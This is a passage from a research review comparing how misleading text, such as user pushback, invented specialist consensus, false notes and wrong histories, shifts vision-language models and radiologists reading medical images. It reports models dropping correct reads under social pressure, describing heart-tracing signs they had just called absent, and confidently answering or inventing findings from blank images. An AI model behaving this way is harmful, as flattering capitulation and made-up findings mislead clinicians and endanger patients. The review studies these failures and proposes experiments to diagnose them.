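When met with doubt alone, the model kept 21 answers with the real picture and 27 with the blank one, so keeping an answer did not show that it had a picture to rely on. Citing invented specialists changed nearly every answer, which left little room for a difference between the two pictures. A second commercial model changed its answers far less often but showed the same pattern, changing 34.2% with the real picture and 36.8% with the blank one.

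The text alone was enough to answer most of the questions, so the model may not have used the real picture even when it had it. But on the four questions that needed the picture, the model also abandoned every correct answer at the first challenge in both versions. On one of them, it had read a heart tracing correctly and explained why the user's preferred diagnosis did not fit. After the user cited the specialists, the model described the same tracing as showing the signs it had just said were absent.

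The model's warnings were also unreliable. Its responses noted that the image was blank on 35 of the 60 questions, but still gave a confident answer to 29 of those 35. In one case, when the user only asked whether it was sure, the response reported a tracing in the blank image.

Felizzi and colleagues' result is compatible with the trade-off that Aranya and Desai propose, because Felizzi and colleagues compare the same model with and without the picture, while Aranya and Desai compare different models. For example, one model might read images well and abandon 95% of its answers under pressure, while another reads them badly and abandons 40%. If neither rate depends on whether the picture is present, the better reader gives in more often, but each model is as likely to abandon an answer based on the picture as a guess made without it.

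All 110 answers that changed at the first mention of specialists moved to the option the user had named. Either deference or learned trust in the text could explain this, since a specialist consensus would normally be good evidence. More than half of the answers also changed when the user only expressed doubt. Trust in the text cannot explain that, because bare doubt contains no evidence about the picture. Deference can, although the model changed its answer an average of 7.4 times in ten turns, which suggests that it had no settled answer.

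### An experiment that could decide

Neglect of the image is the best explanation for LLaVA-Med, but not for GPT-5 or MedGemma, which use it at least in part. The results with unsigned notes and degraded images favour learned trust in text, and the results in which the user expresses doubt without making a claim favour deference to the user. Most of the experiments on pressure cannot separate learned trust from deference, because the user both makes a claim and wants agreement.

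A better experiment would start with films that the model reads correctly several times when given a neutral question. VLind-Bench, a test of language bias that *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) describes, takes a similar precaution by checking a model's perception first. The researcher would then add the same false finding in the same words, changing three things independently:

- the source, which is either the user's own opinion or an unsigned note in the record;
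- the stated reliability of that source, such as right nine times in ten or no better than chance;
- the film, which is sharp, blurred or blank.

If the model does not use the film, its answers should be the same for all three versions of the film. If it defers to the user, the user's opinion should change more answers than the note does, even when the prompt describes both as no better than chance. If it has learned to rely on text, the user's opinion and the note should change equally many answers when their stated reliability is equal, and the false finding should change fewer answers as that reliability falls and more as the film becomes blurrier.

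Finding out why a model favours the text over the image would require changing its training. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same films and reports, one with each patient's true indication and the other with some indications taken from the wrong patients. If models learn to trust the indication because it is usually right in training, the second copy should be harder to mislead. Testing each copy before and after training on human approval would show how much that stage adds to its deference to the text. These comparisons need a developer's cooperation or an open model small enough to retrain.

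## How history and expectation change radiologists' reads

In 1963, Schreiber compared radiologists' reads of 100 chest films with and without the clinical history. Later researchers gave radiologists false histories, hints about how common a disease was, or wrong computer suggestions. Few of them calculated the sensitivity index or the criterion, but their results often indicate whether this information helped radiologists tell abnormal images from normal ones or only made them more willing to report a finding.

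### Framing, anchoring and reliance on old reports

*Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021) defines a dozen terms radiologists use for errors that begin with something other than the image, and illustrates them with real cases. Four of the terms concern what a reader was told or already believed.

| Term | What the radiologist does | Case |
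|---|---|---|
| Framing | Lets the request set the limits of the read | A request asked about kidney stones. The radiologist reported a shrunken kidney and overlooked signs of a perforated bowel cancer. |
| Anchoring | Keeps a first diagnosis although later findings conflict with it | A radiologist decided that an injured girl had a torn airway and rejected a better explanation. |
| Confirmation bias | Looks for evidence that supports a diagnosis already made | The same radiologist searched the literature for exceptional cases that fitted the tear. |
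| Satisfaction of report | Trusts an earlier report and repeats its error | Successive reports noted scarring at the top of the lungs while a cancer grew inside it. |

A misleading request is strictly a case of framing, in which the radiologist gives too much weight to accompanying words received before forming any impression of the image. In anchoring, the radiologist holds to a first impression and gives too little weight to later information. In the girl's case, a clinician phoned to say that inserting her breathing tube had been difficult, and asked whether a blocked airway could explain the collapsed lung. The radiologist dismissed the idea, but the clinician was right.

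Medical writers do not always distinguish between anchoring, satisfaction of report and framing. In *Why we still miss breast cancers*, Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026) write that anchoring often results from relying too heavily on previous reports, which Onder and colleagues call satisfaction of report. In their radiology test, Dietrich and colleagues used an "anchoring" prompt that supplied a misleading fact with the question, so by radiologists' stricter definitions it tested framing.

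It is hard to count the errors that framing causes. Brady cites Kim and Mansfield's classification of 1,269 errors that staff reviewed at case conferences in a US Army medical centre. Uncritical reliance on an earlier report accounted for 6% of the errors and an inaccurate or incomplete history for 2%, but the classification has no category for framing. Onder and colleagues classify the overlooked bowel cancer as under-reading, the largest category in Kim and Mansfield's data at 42%, so misleading requests could have contributed to far more than 2% of the errors.

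The wording of a request can also improve a report. In a study that Castillo and colleagues review, Cohen and Ellett looked at children's abdominal X-rays taken after a feeding tube was inserted. Radiologists reported the position of the tube's tip in 134 of 141 cases when asked for it in the request, and in only 4 of 13 when not asked.

### Experiments in which history helped

Castillo and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of clinical information, 16 of which measured accuracy. They concluded, as Loy and Irwig (2004) did in an earlier review, that the information makes radiologists more accurate. In a typical study, a few radiologists read the same images twice, weeks or months apart, and had the full history for only one of the readings. The next table summarises eight such experiments, by McNeil (1983), Berbaum (one in 1986 and two in 1988), Cooperstein (1990), Rickett (1992), Song (1992)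 and Sarwar (2014).

| Experiment | Images | Readers | What the history added | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNeil, 1983 | 89 head CT scans | 4 | Everything known when the doctor requested the scan | Accuracy up 3.3% |
| Berbaum, 1986 | 43 chest films | 6 | A tentative diagnosis | More accurate |
| Berbaum, 1988 | 40 limb films | 7 | The site of the injury | More accurate |
| Berbaum, 1988 | 44 chest films | 6 | A tentative diagnosis | Better on complex lesions, not on simple nodules |
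| Cooperstein, 1990 | 247 chest films | 5 | A general history | No significant difference |
| Rickett, 1992 | 50 limb films | 7 | The exact site of the symptoms | Correct reads up from 72.3% to 80.3% |
| Song, 1992 | 109 X-rays | 8 | The request and the patient's chart | Area under the ROC curve up from 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Sarwar, 2014 | 226 foot films | 7 | A drawing that marked the painful spot | Fractures found up from 67% to 73%; normal films called normal, 93% to 94% |

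The evidence is of moderate quality. Castillo and colleagues gave the studies a median score of 4 on a nine-point scale. They left Berbaum's 1986 experiment out of their synthesis because it scored only 2. Berbaum's later chest experiment used a looser threshold for statistical significance, 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05.

With a written history alone, Sarwar's readers had a hit rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 7% (sensitivity index d′ = 1.9, criterion c = 0.52). With the drawing, the rates were 73% and 6% (d′ = 2.2, c = 0.47). The drawing helped them tell broken feet from intact ones somewhat better, while their criterion hardly moved. Rickett's readers also missed fewer injuries once they knew where it hurt, but overall accuracy could rise through either better discrimination or a change in criterion.

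The area under the ROC curve, which Song measured, is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal image more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. Because the measure compares the images with each other, it does not depend on where the reader sets the criterion. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions with equal spread,

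d′ = √2 × z(area)

so an increase from 0.75 to 0.84 corresponds to an increase in d′ from about 0.95 to 1.4. This does not prove that Song's readers saw more in the X-rays. They also had the patient's chart, and a reader who used it to judge which patients were likely to be ill would score higher even with the same view of the film. The drawing in Sarwar's experiment is less open to this explanation, since a sore foot may or may not be broken.

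Specific information seems to help more than general information. A radiologist who knows which finger hurts can study that finger, but one who knows only that the patient has a cough has little idea where to look. Cooperstein's general histories did not help readers find nodules, pneumothorax or interstitial disease (disease of the tissue between the air sacs). Radiologists probably look for nodules and pneumothorax on every chest film anyway, which would also explain why a tentative diagnosis did not help Berbaum's readers find simple nodules. Von Kummer (1996) also found no benefit from telling six readers which side of the body was weak in 45 patients with suspected stroke. The readers already knew that every scan came from a stroke patient, so knowing the weak side may not have told them much more.

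The timing of the history also matters. In the experiment on children's films mentioned earlier, Berbaum (1994) had nine readers interpret 64 films. The area under the ROC curve was 0.675 without a history, 0.745 when readers had it before looking, and 0.693 when they received it afterwards. The last figure was not significantly better than with no history, so the history seems to help by guiding the search.

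Some of the gains may come from the experiments' design. Most readers had the fuller history on their second reading, when they might have remembered some of the images. The gap between readings ranged from 30 minutes in von Kummer's study to six months in Sarwar's. Only one of the studies in the review had a control group.

When most patients in a study have cancer, a greater readiness to report it can also raise accuracy, even if the reader is no better at recognising it. In the more recent *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three readers assessed scans of 84 patients, 64 of whom had active cancer. They correctly identified whether a primary tumour was present in 87% of reports with the clinical history and 77% without it. But 192 of the 252 reports concerned patients with cancer, so a reader who reported a tumour every time would have scored 76%.

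Brady thinks the effect of missing information may be overestimated. He cites an experiment by Tudor (1997) in which five experienced radiologists read normal and abnormal X-rays in two sessions five months apart. Their mean accuracy was 77% without clinical information and 80% with it.

### When the history points the wrong way

In 1981, Doubilet and Herman gave radiologists chest films with eight abnormalities and varied the accompanying history. The readers found 38% of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated and 84% when it suggested the abnormality. The findings were subtle but unambiguous, so the history could have helped readers notice them.

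A shift in the criterion alone could raise the hit rate from 38% to 84%. If a reader's false-alarm rate started at 1%, that shift would raise it to about 15%, with d′ unchanged. The nine false positives, all of which fitted the suggestive history, show that some such shift occurred, but we can't tell how much of the improvement it explains without knowing how many opportunities for false alarms there were.

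Babcook's 1993 experiment gives clearer evidence of a criterion shift. Four radiologists read 50 equivocal chest films of children, some of whom had bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. They read each film twice, once with a history that matched it and once with one that contradicted it. When the history suggested bronchiolitis, the radiologists reported more signs of the disease on the normal films, but the number did not change significantly on films of children who had it. Castillo and colleagues put the increase in reported features at around 25% to 50%.

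Overall, Babcook's readers raised more false alarms and performed slightly worse, meaning their criterion was lower and their sensitivity index was, if anything, also lower. Castillo and colleagues list this study among those showing a significant improvement in their summary of ROC results, but their table shows the opposite result.

The history also changed the findings that Babcook's readers reported, which is harder to justify than a change of diagnosis. Hyperinflation, one of the features in the experiment, means that the lungs contain too much air, and a history cannot make them larger on the image.

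The same effect occurs when people read electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. In *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation*, Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999) gave ten tracings to 30 medical students, 15 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 15 cardiologists. Each tracing came with a history suggesting the correct diagnosis, a history suggesting the most plausible wrong one, or no history.

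A correct history raised accuracy by 4% to 12%, depending on the reader's training. A misleading one lowered it by 5% for cardiologists, 19% for students and 25% for residents. The history also changed which features readers listed from the tracing, including features that fitted the wrong diagnosis.

If these figures are percentage points, even the largest gain from a correct history would make up for the residents' loss from a misleading one only if histories were right more than about two-thirds of the time (25 ÷ 37). Accuracy rose with correct histories and fell with misleading ones, as it would if the history shifted readers' preference between two diagnoses. Better perception could explain the gains but not the losses. Hatala and colleagues did not ask readers to tell normal tracings from abnormal ones, so the usual sensitivity index and criterion do not apply directly.

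*Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, a later study that used only true case descriptions, found small gains overall. Residents and senior students improved by only 3 percentage points on heart rhythm disturbances.

Elmore, Wells, Howard and Feinstein had ten radiologists read the mammograms of 100 women twice, five months apart. Eighteen of the women had breast cancer. The radiologists had the clinical history at the first reading for half of the women and at the second reading for the other half, so any improvement at the second reading could not favour either condition. The researchers also showed five cases a third time with a deliberately leading false history.

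*Interpreting mammograms* (University of Washington, 1996) reported that a worrying history prompted extra tests in women without cancer. A history with nothing alarming could falsely reassure readers, who then missed opportunities to diagnose cancer. Both errors would occur if readers lowered their threshold for suspicion when the history was worrying and raised it when it was not. Adjusting the threshold this way can be rational if the history predicts cancer well, but in this experiment it also led to unnecessary tests and missed cancers.

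Mistakes in actual requests, not chosen by a researcher to be persuasive, have also misled radiologists. Leslie (2000) had radiologists report 50 CT examinations, first knowing only the patient's name, age and sex, and then with the original request. The request changed 19 of 100 reports, mostly for the better. Five cases had wrong information in the request, and in three of these the report became less accurate. Five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

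A missing history can also cause a false finding, because the reader may assume one. Onder and colleagues describe a radiologist who reported remains of a tumour and scarring from radiotherapy on the chest CT of a woman with a cough. The referrer replied that she had never had cancer or radiotherapy. She had inhaled smoke from burning wood or similar fuel for years, and after a second look the radiologist attributed the changes to the smoke.

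*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) describes a radiologist who mistook a gap in a melanoma patient's breastbone for a metastasis (a secondary tumour). Surgeons had cut through the bone to reach the spine. The radiologist did not know about the operation, and an accurate history would have prevented the false finding.

### Expecting many abnormal images

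A radiologist can expect disease without knowing anything about the particular patient. If most of the films in a batch are abnormal, it is sensible to be more suspicious of the next doubtful shadow. But if someone has wrongly told the radiologist that most are abnormal, the same suspicion leads to false findings.

Castillo and colleagues cite an experiment by Littlefair in which radiologists who expected more abnormal images were more likely to report abnormalities on normal ones. These radiologists used a lower criterion for reporting an abnormality, at least on normal images. Whether their sensitivity index also changed depends on how many more real abnormalities they found. Castillo and colleagues caution that the experiment used extreme expectations that may not reflect clinical practice.

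In *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues (2016) studied the expectation of an abnormality and prior knowledge of the outcome. Twelve board-certified radiologists looked for lesions on 40 chest images, half of them abnormal, and then read the same images again. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologic Decision Making Affected by Outcomes Knowledge* (2016), they were given a general history of at least three weeks of coughing for the first reading, and the second took place two weeks later.

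Castillo and colleagues conclude that expectation can lead readers to report too much, but that highly specific information can also improve how often they mark a lesion in the right place. Checking where readers place their marks helps separate these effects. A reader who only became more willing to report lesions would mark more of them everywhere, including on healthy lung, while a reader who knew where to look should mark more of the real ones.

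These experiments also contain far more disease than most clinics see. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied the effect of high prevalence by giving screening radiologists equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. Readers who realise that half the cases are cancers have good reason to lower their criterion for reporting cancer, so the false-alarm rate from such a study may not apply to ordinary screening.

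### Wrong suggestions from a computer

For a radiologist, the closest equivalent to a user with a confident wrong opinion is probably a computer that suggests a specific wrong answer. Undue reliance on such a suggestion is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms and rated them on the standard BI-RADS scale, where low categories mean that the breast looks normal or has a harmless finding and high ones mean that cancer is likely.

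The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram. The suggestions for the first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
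| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced reader got about two or three of the 12 misleading cases right, and a very experienced reader got five or six. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that placed a mammogram in too high a category. Their mean bias score for these suggestions was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

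The drop from 80% to 20% combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with radiologists reading without the system. If inexperienced readers would have been right 60% of the time alone, correct suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones removed 40. If they would have been right 40% of the time, wrong suggestions removed only 20 points. Without an image-only read for comparison, the experiment cannot give a switch-to-wrong rate.

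*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a recent simulation with residents, counts every answer that matches the wrong suggestion, a weakness it shares with the EchoBench sycophancy rate.

Some trust in the system was also reasonable. For a reader who began with no opinion about its reliability and then saw it give ten right answers out of ten, the standard estimate of the chance that its next answer would be right is 11 in 12, or about 92%. A radiologist less sure than that about a borderline mammogram could sensibly defer to the system. Trust should have weakened once the errors began, but only if the reader recognised them, which is hard for someone already inclined to believe the system.

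*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measures responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use. The error rate, 12 in 40, is also high. Users might soon stop trusting a real system that was wrong that often, although one that was wrong less often would give them less practice at catching its mistakes.

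*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include a baseline. Nine readers each checked brain scans from 20 cases for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, once in the conventional way and once with the output of an AI system. Some of the AI findings were false, such as a harmless widening where a small artery branches off. The table gives the share of readings in which the reader rated the scan as unremarkable despite a false AI finding.

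| Readers' experience | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

The inexperienced readers gave 12 fewer unremarkable ratings when the AI marked something, so the suggestion raised their suspicion. Very experienced readers gave the same number both times. However, "unremarkable" was a 1, the lowest rating on a graded scale, so a reader who moved from 1 to 2 had become slightly more suspicious but had not necessarily diagnosed an aneurysm.

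Computers can also lead readers to miss real abnormalities. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the AI wrongly cleared some mammograms with cancer. The radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases less often and for a shorter time. The AI's suggestion therefore seems to have affected their search as well as their decision, as the history did in Berbaum's experiments. However, they could have looked for less time because they decided quickly, so the tracking does not show whether the search or the decision changed first.

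These results cannot be divided neatly into sensitivity index and criterion, because a false alarm from the computer can only accompany a healthy patient and a false reassurance can only accompany a sick one. To separate the two measures, a researcher would have to compare reads of sick and healthy patients whose images came with the same suggestion, and compare both groups with reads made without it.

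*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons residents gave for revising a mammogram read after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than their own judgement, or that they had another reason or no clear one. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident who looks at the image again and finds a missed lesion has used the suggestion well, but one who becomes more certain without looking again has treated the AI's agreement as evidence from the image.

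A wrong suggestion can do harm without changing the read. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), some residents received an ECG with a computer message wrongly stating that the heart muscle was short of blood, and others received the same ECG without the message. The message made no significant difference to how they interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others.

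Even among residents who read the tracing as showing a shortage of blood, the message raised that share from 25% to 54%. The study used a single ECG, so the size of the effect may differ for other ECGs. But the result suggests that scoring only the read would miss some of the harm, because a doctor can discount a false suggestion when describing a tracing and still act on it when choosing treatment.

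### How far experience protects

In all three experiments that compared levels of experience, the most experienced readers were affected least. Misleading histories lowered cardiologists' accuracy by 5%, compared with 25% for residents. Very experienced radiologists ignored the false aneurysms. On mammograms, however, even very experienced readers were right less than half of the time when given wrong suggestions.

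The mammography result may differ because the suggestion came from a source that had already given ten correct answers, or because choosing among BI-RADS categories involves more judgement than deciding whether an artery bulges. The aneurysm experiment also had only nine readers at three levels of experience, so one unusually stubborn or trusting reader could change a group's result considerably.

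In *Seeing isn't necessarily believing*, Fawver, Thomas and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from such biases, and reported that misleading context influenced their perception and decisions. Experience probably helps because an expert gets stronger evidence from the image. By Bayes' rule, a clear view of a normal artery should outweigh a computer's mark, but a reader who can't tell a harmless widening from an aneurysm has little evidence to weigh against the mark. This would make experts most vulnerable on images that are ambiguous even to them, such as the equivocal films in Babcook's experiment.

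## How model suggestibility compares with human anchoring

Writers on AI in radiology often describe misled models in the vocabulary of human bias. RSNA quotes a commentator on Dietrich's experiment, Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh, who called its misleading prompts "recognizably human". The claim that models anchor as radiologists do depends on four premises:

1. Both change their read of an unchanged image when the accompanying words change.
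2. Both move toward the finding that the words suggest.
3. The shifts are of similar size.
4. The causes are alike.

Leading questions and misleading clinical histories involve framing more than anchoring in the strict sense, because models tend to drop their first impression when challenged, whereas anchoring would make them keep it.

### A changed read of an unchanged image

The radiologists in Babcook's study reported more signs of bronchiolitis on the same normal films when the history suggested the disease, and the models in MC-CXR changed many of their correct reads after misleading text. However, radiologists also change their reads when nobody tries to mislead them. Brady cites a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal CT scans, half of which they had originally reported themselves. They disagreed in a major way with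 their own earlier reports 32% of the time.

A single changed read therefore proves little about a radiologist. But random variation would not consistently add signs of whichever disease the history mentioned, so it cannot explain Babcook's result. Clinical history can influence the findings that people report, as it can with models.

Models also react to wording that carries no clinical information. Restrepo and colleagues gave each model the same task in four wordings with the same meaning and measured how well its answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the experiment with swapped films and texts, GPT-5 scored 0.75 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.76, but MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.42 and Janus-Pro 0.05. Most reader studies changed the content of the clinical history, not its phrasing, so they do not show whether radiologists would be more consistent than the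 models.

### Clinicians and models given the same misleading detail

No published experiment appears to have shown radiologists and models the same images with the same misleading words. The closest comparison uses written cases. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar gave 47 clinicians (physicians, doctors in training and medical students) and 22 models short cases with four possible diagnoses. Each case had two versions, identical except for one detail that suggested a less likely diagnosis. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had fever, cough and aching muscles for five days, and the answer key lists a common respiratory infection. The second version adds that he returned from Nigeria a week ago, which suggests malaria. Both versions include malaria as an option.

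The table compares the clinicians' and models' answers on the 21 cases the clinicians saw. The three strongest models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Chose the suggested diagnosis, without / with the detail | Correct, without / with the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% / 27.8% | 86.3% / 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% / 84.9% | 90.9% / 12.4% |
| Three strongest models | 0.1% / 59.4% | 99.1% / 39.0% |

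Both clinicians and models moved toward the suggested diagnosis. With the misleading detail present, 157 of the clinicians' 256 wrong answers (61%) were the suggested diagnosis, compared with 11 of 77 (14%) without it. With the detail, about 97% of the models' wrong answers were the suggested diagnosis. The clinicians also made more errors of other kinds with the detail (99, up from 66), so it seems to have unsettled some of them without persuading them, while the models' other errors became less common.

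The detail influenced the models much more than the clinicians. It increased how often clinicians chose the suggested diagnosis by 26 percentage points, compared with 84 points for all the models and 59 for the three strongest. Even GPT-5.5, the least affected model, chose it 53.6% of the time, about twice the clinicians' rate.

The exact size of the gap is doubtful because the 21 cases were unusually effective at misleading models. Across the full set of 100 cases, the detail moved the three strongest models by only 28 points (from 22.6% to 50.7%). The clinicians never saw the other 79 cases, so nobody knows whether the gap would hold on them.

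The answer key also has the least support for the versions that include the detail, where it matters most. Nadkarni and Omar cite the clinicians' 86.3% agreement as independent support for the key, but that figure comes from the versions without the detail. With the detail, barely more than half of the clinicians agreed with the key. Malaria is one of the most common serious causes of fever in travellers returning from West Africa, and a doctor who picks it may be choosing what to rule out first. If the detail should have changed some answers, part of the models' shift was justified.

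The size of the shift depended on the instructions as well as the model. On the full set, a prompt that told the three strongest models to prioritise how common each disease is cut their choice of the suggested diagnosis to 25.6%, and a prompt that stressed rare and serious diseases raised it to 73.5%. Neither the models nor the clinicians worked as they would on a ward. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, and the clinicians, on an anonymous form, typically took about ten seconds per answer.

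The model and clinician shifts still do not look similar. On the only matched cases, every model was more suggestible than the clinicians as a group, so the third premise fails there. It remains untested for images. The models date from June 2026 or earlier.

Some imaging studies give people and models the same images but don't compare how they respond to misleading text. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) compares models with three medical students on images of unusual anatomy, where the misleading influence is the expectation of a normal body, not the prompt. *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* compares the accuracy of models with that of five neuroradiologists, who diagnosed cases from images and clinical histories, but it doesn't test the effect of false histories.

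### Why separate studies cannot settle the size

Comparing drops in accuracy between a reader study and a model study can make the models look more resistant to suggestion than they were. A misleading history lowered residents' accuracy on electrocardiograms by 25%, while a false draft note lowered the average accuracy of the ten models in MC-CXR by about 14 percentage points. But the models read only 24% of the films correctly without the note, so they had little accuracy to lose, and they lost 78% of those correct reads when given it.

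Even two experiments on models can differ this much. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) gave five models (ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2) 200 dental and facial cases, half with an image, and asked for a diagnosis in free text. Accuracy was 58.8% with a neutral prompt and 35.5% when the prompt included a claim that a specialist radiologist favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. On image questions, Dietrich's models fell from a similar 59.5% to 14.6% under a confident false statement. The second drop is about twice the first, but the experiments differ in cases, models, language (Geduk and colleagues worked in Turkish) and answer format.

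The answer format alone could make a large difference, because a radiologist in doubt can report a possible fracture and recommend a CT scan, while a model that must answer with one letter cannot express doubt.

There is also no single human rate to compare models with. Lotfinia and colleagues had three board-certified radiologists answer questions about 80 chest films, all of which showed the finding they were asked about. The radiologists scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3%, and agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance. Some of that spread may reflect how readily each said "yes", since "yes" was always correct. A model could look better or worse than radiologists depending on which of the three it was compared with.

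Readers in an experiment also know they are being tested. They may look harder than usual or suspect that a striking clinical history is meant to mislead them, and either would make them seem more resistant to anchoring than they are at work.

### Whether the causes are alike

The best argument for the fourth premise is that both human readers and models rely more on the text when the image tells them little. Experienced readers, who get more from an image, resisted false suggestions better than beginners, and the models that Barua and colleagues tested shifted toward the text as the image became blurrier. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) suggests another link, that language models inherit such biases from human-written training text. Radiologists usually write reports after reading the indication, so a model trained on those reports may also learn any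 influence the indication had on what they wrote.

Models and radiologists may still work differently, though, because Bayes' rule describes any reader who combines two uncertain sources. History seems to help radiologists partly by guiding where they look, as Berbaum's experiment on children's films suggested. A model receives every patch of the film at once, so the text may change how much weight each patch gets, but it can't direct the model to a part of the film it hasn't seen.

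Studies of models' internal processing do not point to one cause either. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect* found that numerical anchoring in text shows up mainly in a model's early layers. The wrong answers in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* arose much later, after the models had detected the right visual information. Dietrich suspects that training rewards answers that follow confident phrasing. This loosely resembles a junior doctor's reluctance to contradict a consultant, but a junior doctor can privately disagree and look again later, or ask someone else.

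The fourth premise is therefore true only at a high level of description. That is enough to justify borrowing experimental designs from psychology, but not remedies. For example, the advice to search the whole film before reading the request is meant for human readers, and a model does not search an image in the same way.

### Differences that matter in a hospital

Accurate clinical history usually helps radiologists, and it can help models too. In *Revolution or risk?*, clinical context raised the share of cases in which GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, immediately gave the right diagnosis from 8.3% to 29.1%, but its diagnoses followed the context more than the images. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* found a gain that was not statistically significant, and the models performed worse than the radiologists overall.

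More worryingly, the models in MC-CXR also changed correct reads to wrong ones when the context was true. We don't know whether people do this less, because reader studies mostly report net accuracy, which can show a small gain even when many correct reads became wrong. Leslie's experiment is an exception, and most of the changes it reported were for the better.

When the imaging request contradicts the scan, a radiologist can call the referring clinician or open the patient's file. A model that receives one prompt and must return a report can do neither unless a developer gives it a way to. The weakness is in the workflow as much as in the model, and a developer could at least let the model reply with a question.

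Misleading text can change a model's answer about even a plain fact, as when Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its correct count of two kidneys after a forged prescription contradicted it. Clinical history also changed the findings that Babcook's readers reported, but those films were equivocal. No reader study described above tested whether radiologists could be misled about something as plain as the number of kidneys.

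Radiologists are inconsistent with one another, but their differences also let one catch another's mistake. Hospitals that install the same model share its weaknesses, so if a standard phrase in a request form triggers an error, that error recurs wherever the form is used with the model. A second vendor's model may not help, because different models can be misled by the same wording. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold 1,000 written exam cases in different voices with the same clinical facts. In one case, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease when the case was told in a clinician's voice. When it was retold with a cultural metaphor, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, apparently because they took the metaphor for a hallucination. However, a developer who finds such a fault can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with several thousand radiologists.

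Experience partly protects radiologists, but the evidence that medical training data protects models is mixed. When Restrepo and colleagues swapped in another patient's text, MedGemma 1.5 did better than GPT-5 but still scored only 26%, far below what guessing would achieve. Medical models also did comparatively well in MC-CXR, yet in the experiment by Guo and colleagues they changed their answers after pushback more often than commercial models did. Radiologists get feedback about which confident requests turned out to be wrong, which training on images and finished reports may not include.

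### A second opinion that repeats the first

These differences matter most when the doctor and the model influence each other. A doctor who mentions a suspected pneumothorax in the prompt may mistake a matching answer for an independent second opinion. German trainees in general practice, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, described forming their own view before consulting a language model as a cross-check or for reassurance. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." This approach guards against wrong answers that contradict the trainee's view, but it doesn't help when an answer matches that view because the trainee included it in the question.

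In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one arm the model gave its analysis first. In the other, the physician answered first, and the model then gave an analysis that was meant to be independent. In a later check of 29 cases from each arm, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, and in 3% when the model had.

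Part of that contrast may have causes other than suggestibility. Physicians who had already seen the model's list may have offered diagnoses to add to it, which would lower the overlap in that arm. The physicians were also often right, and in those cases a good independent analysis would match theirs. Using the model second still raised their average score from 75% to 82%, so the agreement did no net harm on these cases. But scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52, and 97% of the physicians who used the model second said its recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list.

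The value of such agreement can be worked out with the likelihood ratio. Let *h* be the model's hit rate and *f* its false-alarm rate when it reads the film without the doctor's opinion, and let *s* be the share of disagreements it drops once it has that opinion. If the doctor has proposed the finding, then

likelihood ratio of agreement = [*h* + (1 − *h*)*s*] ÷ [*f* + (1 − *f*)*s*]

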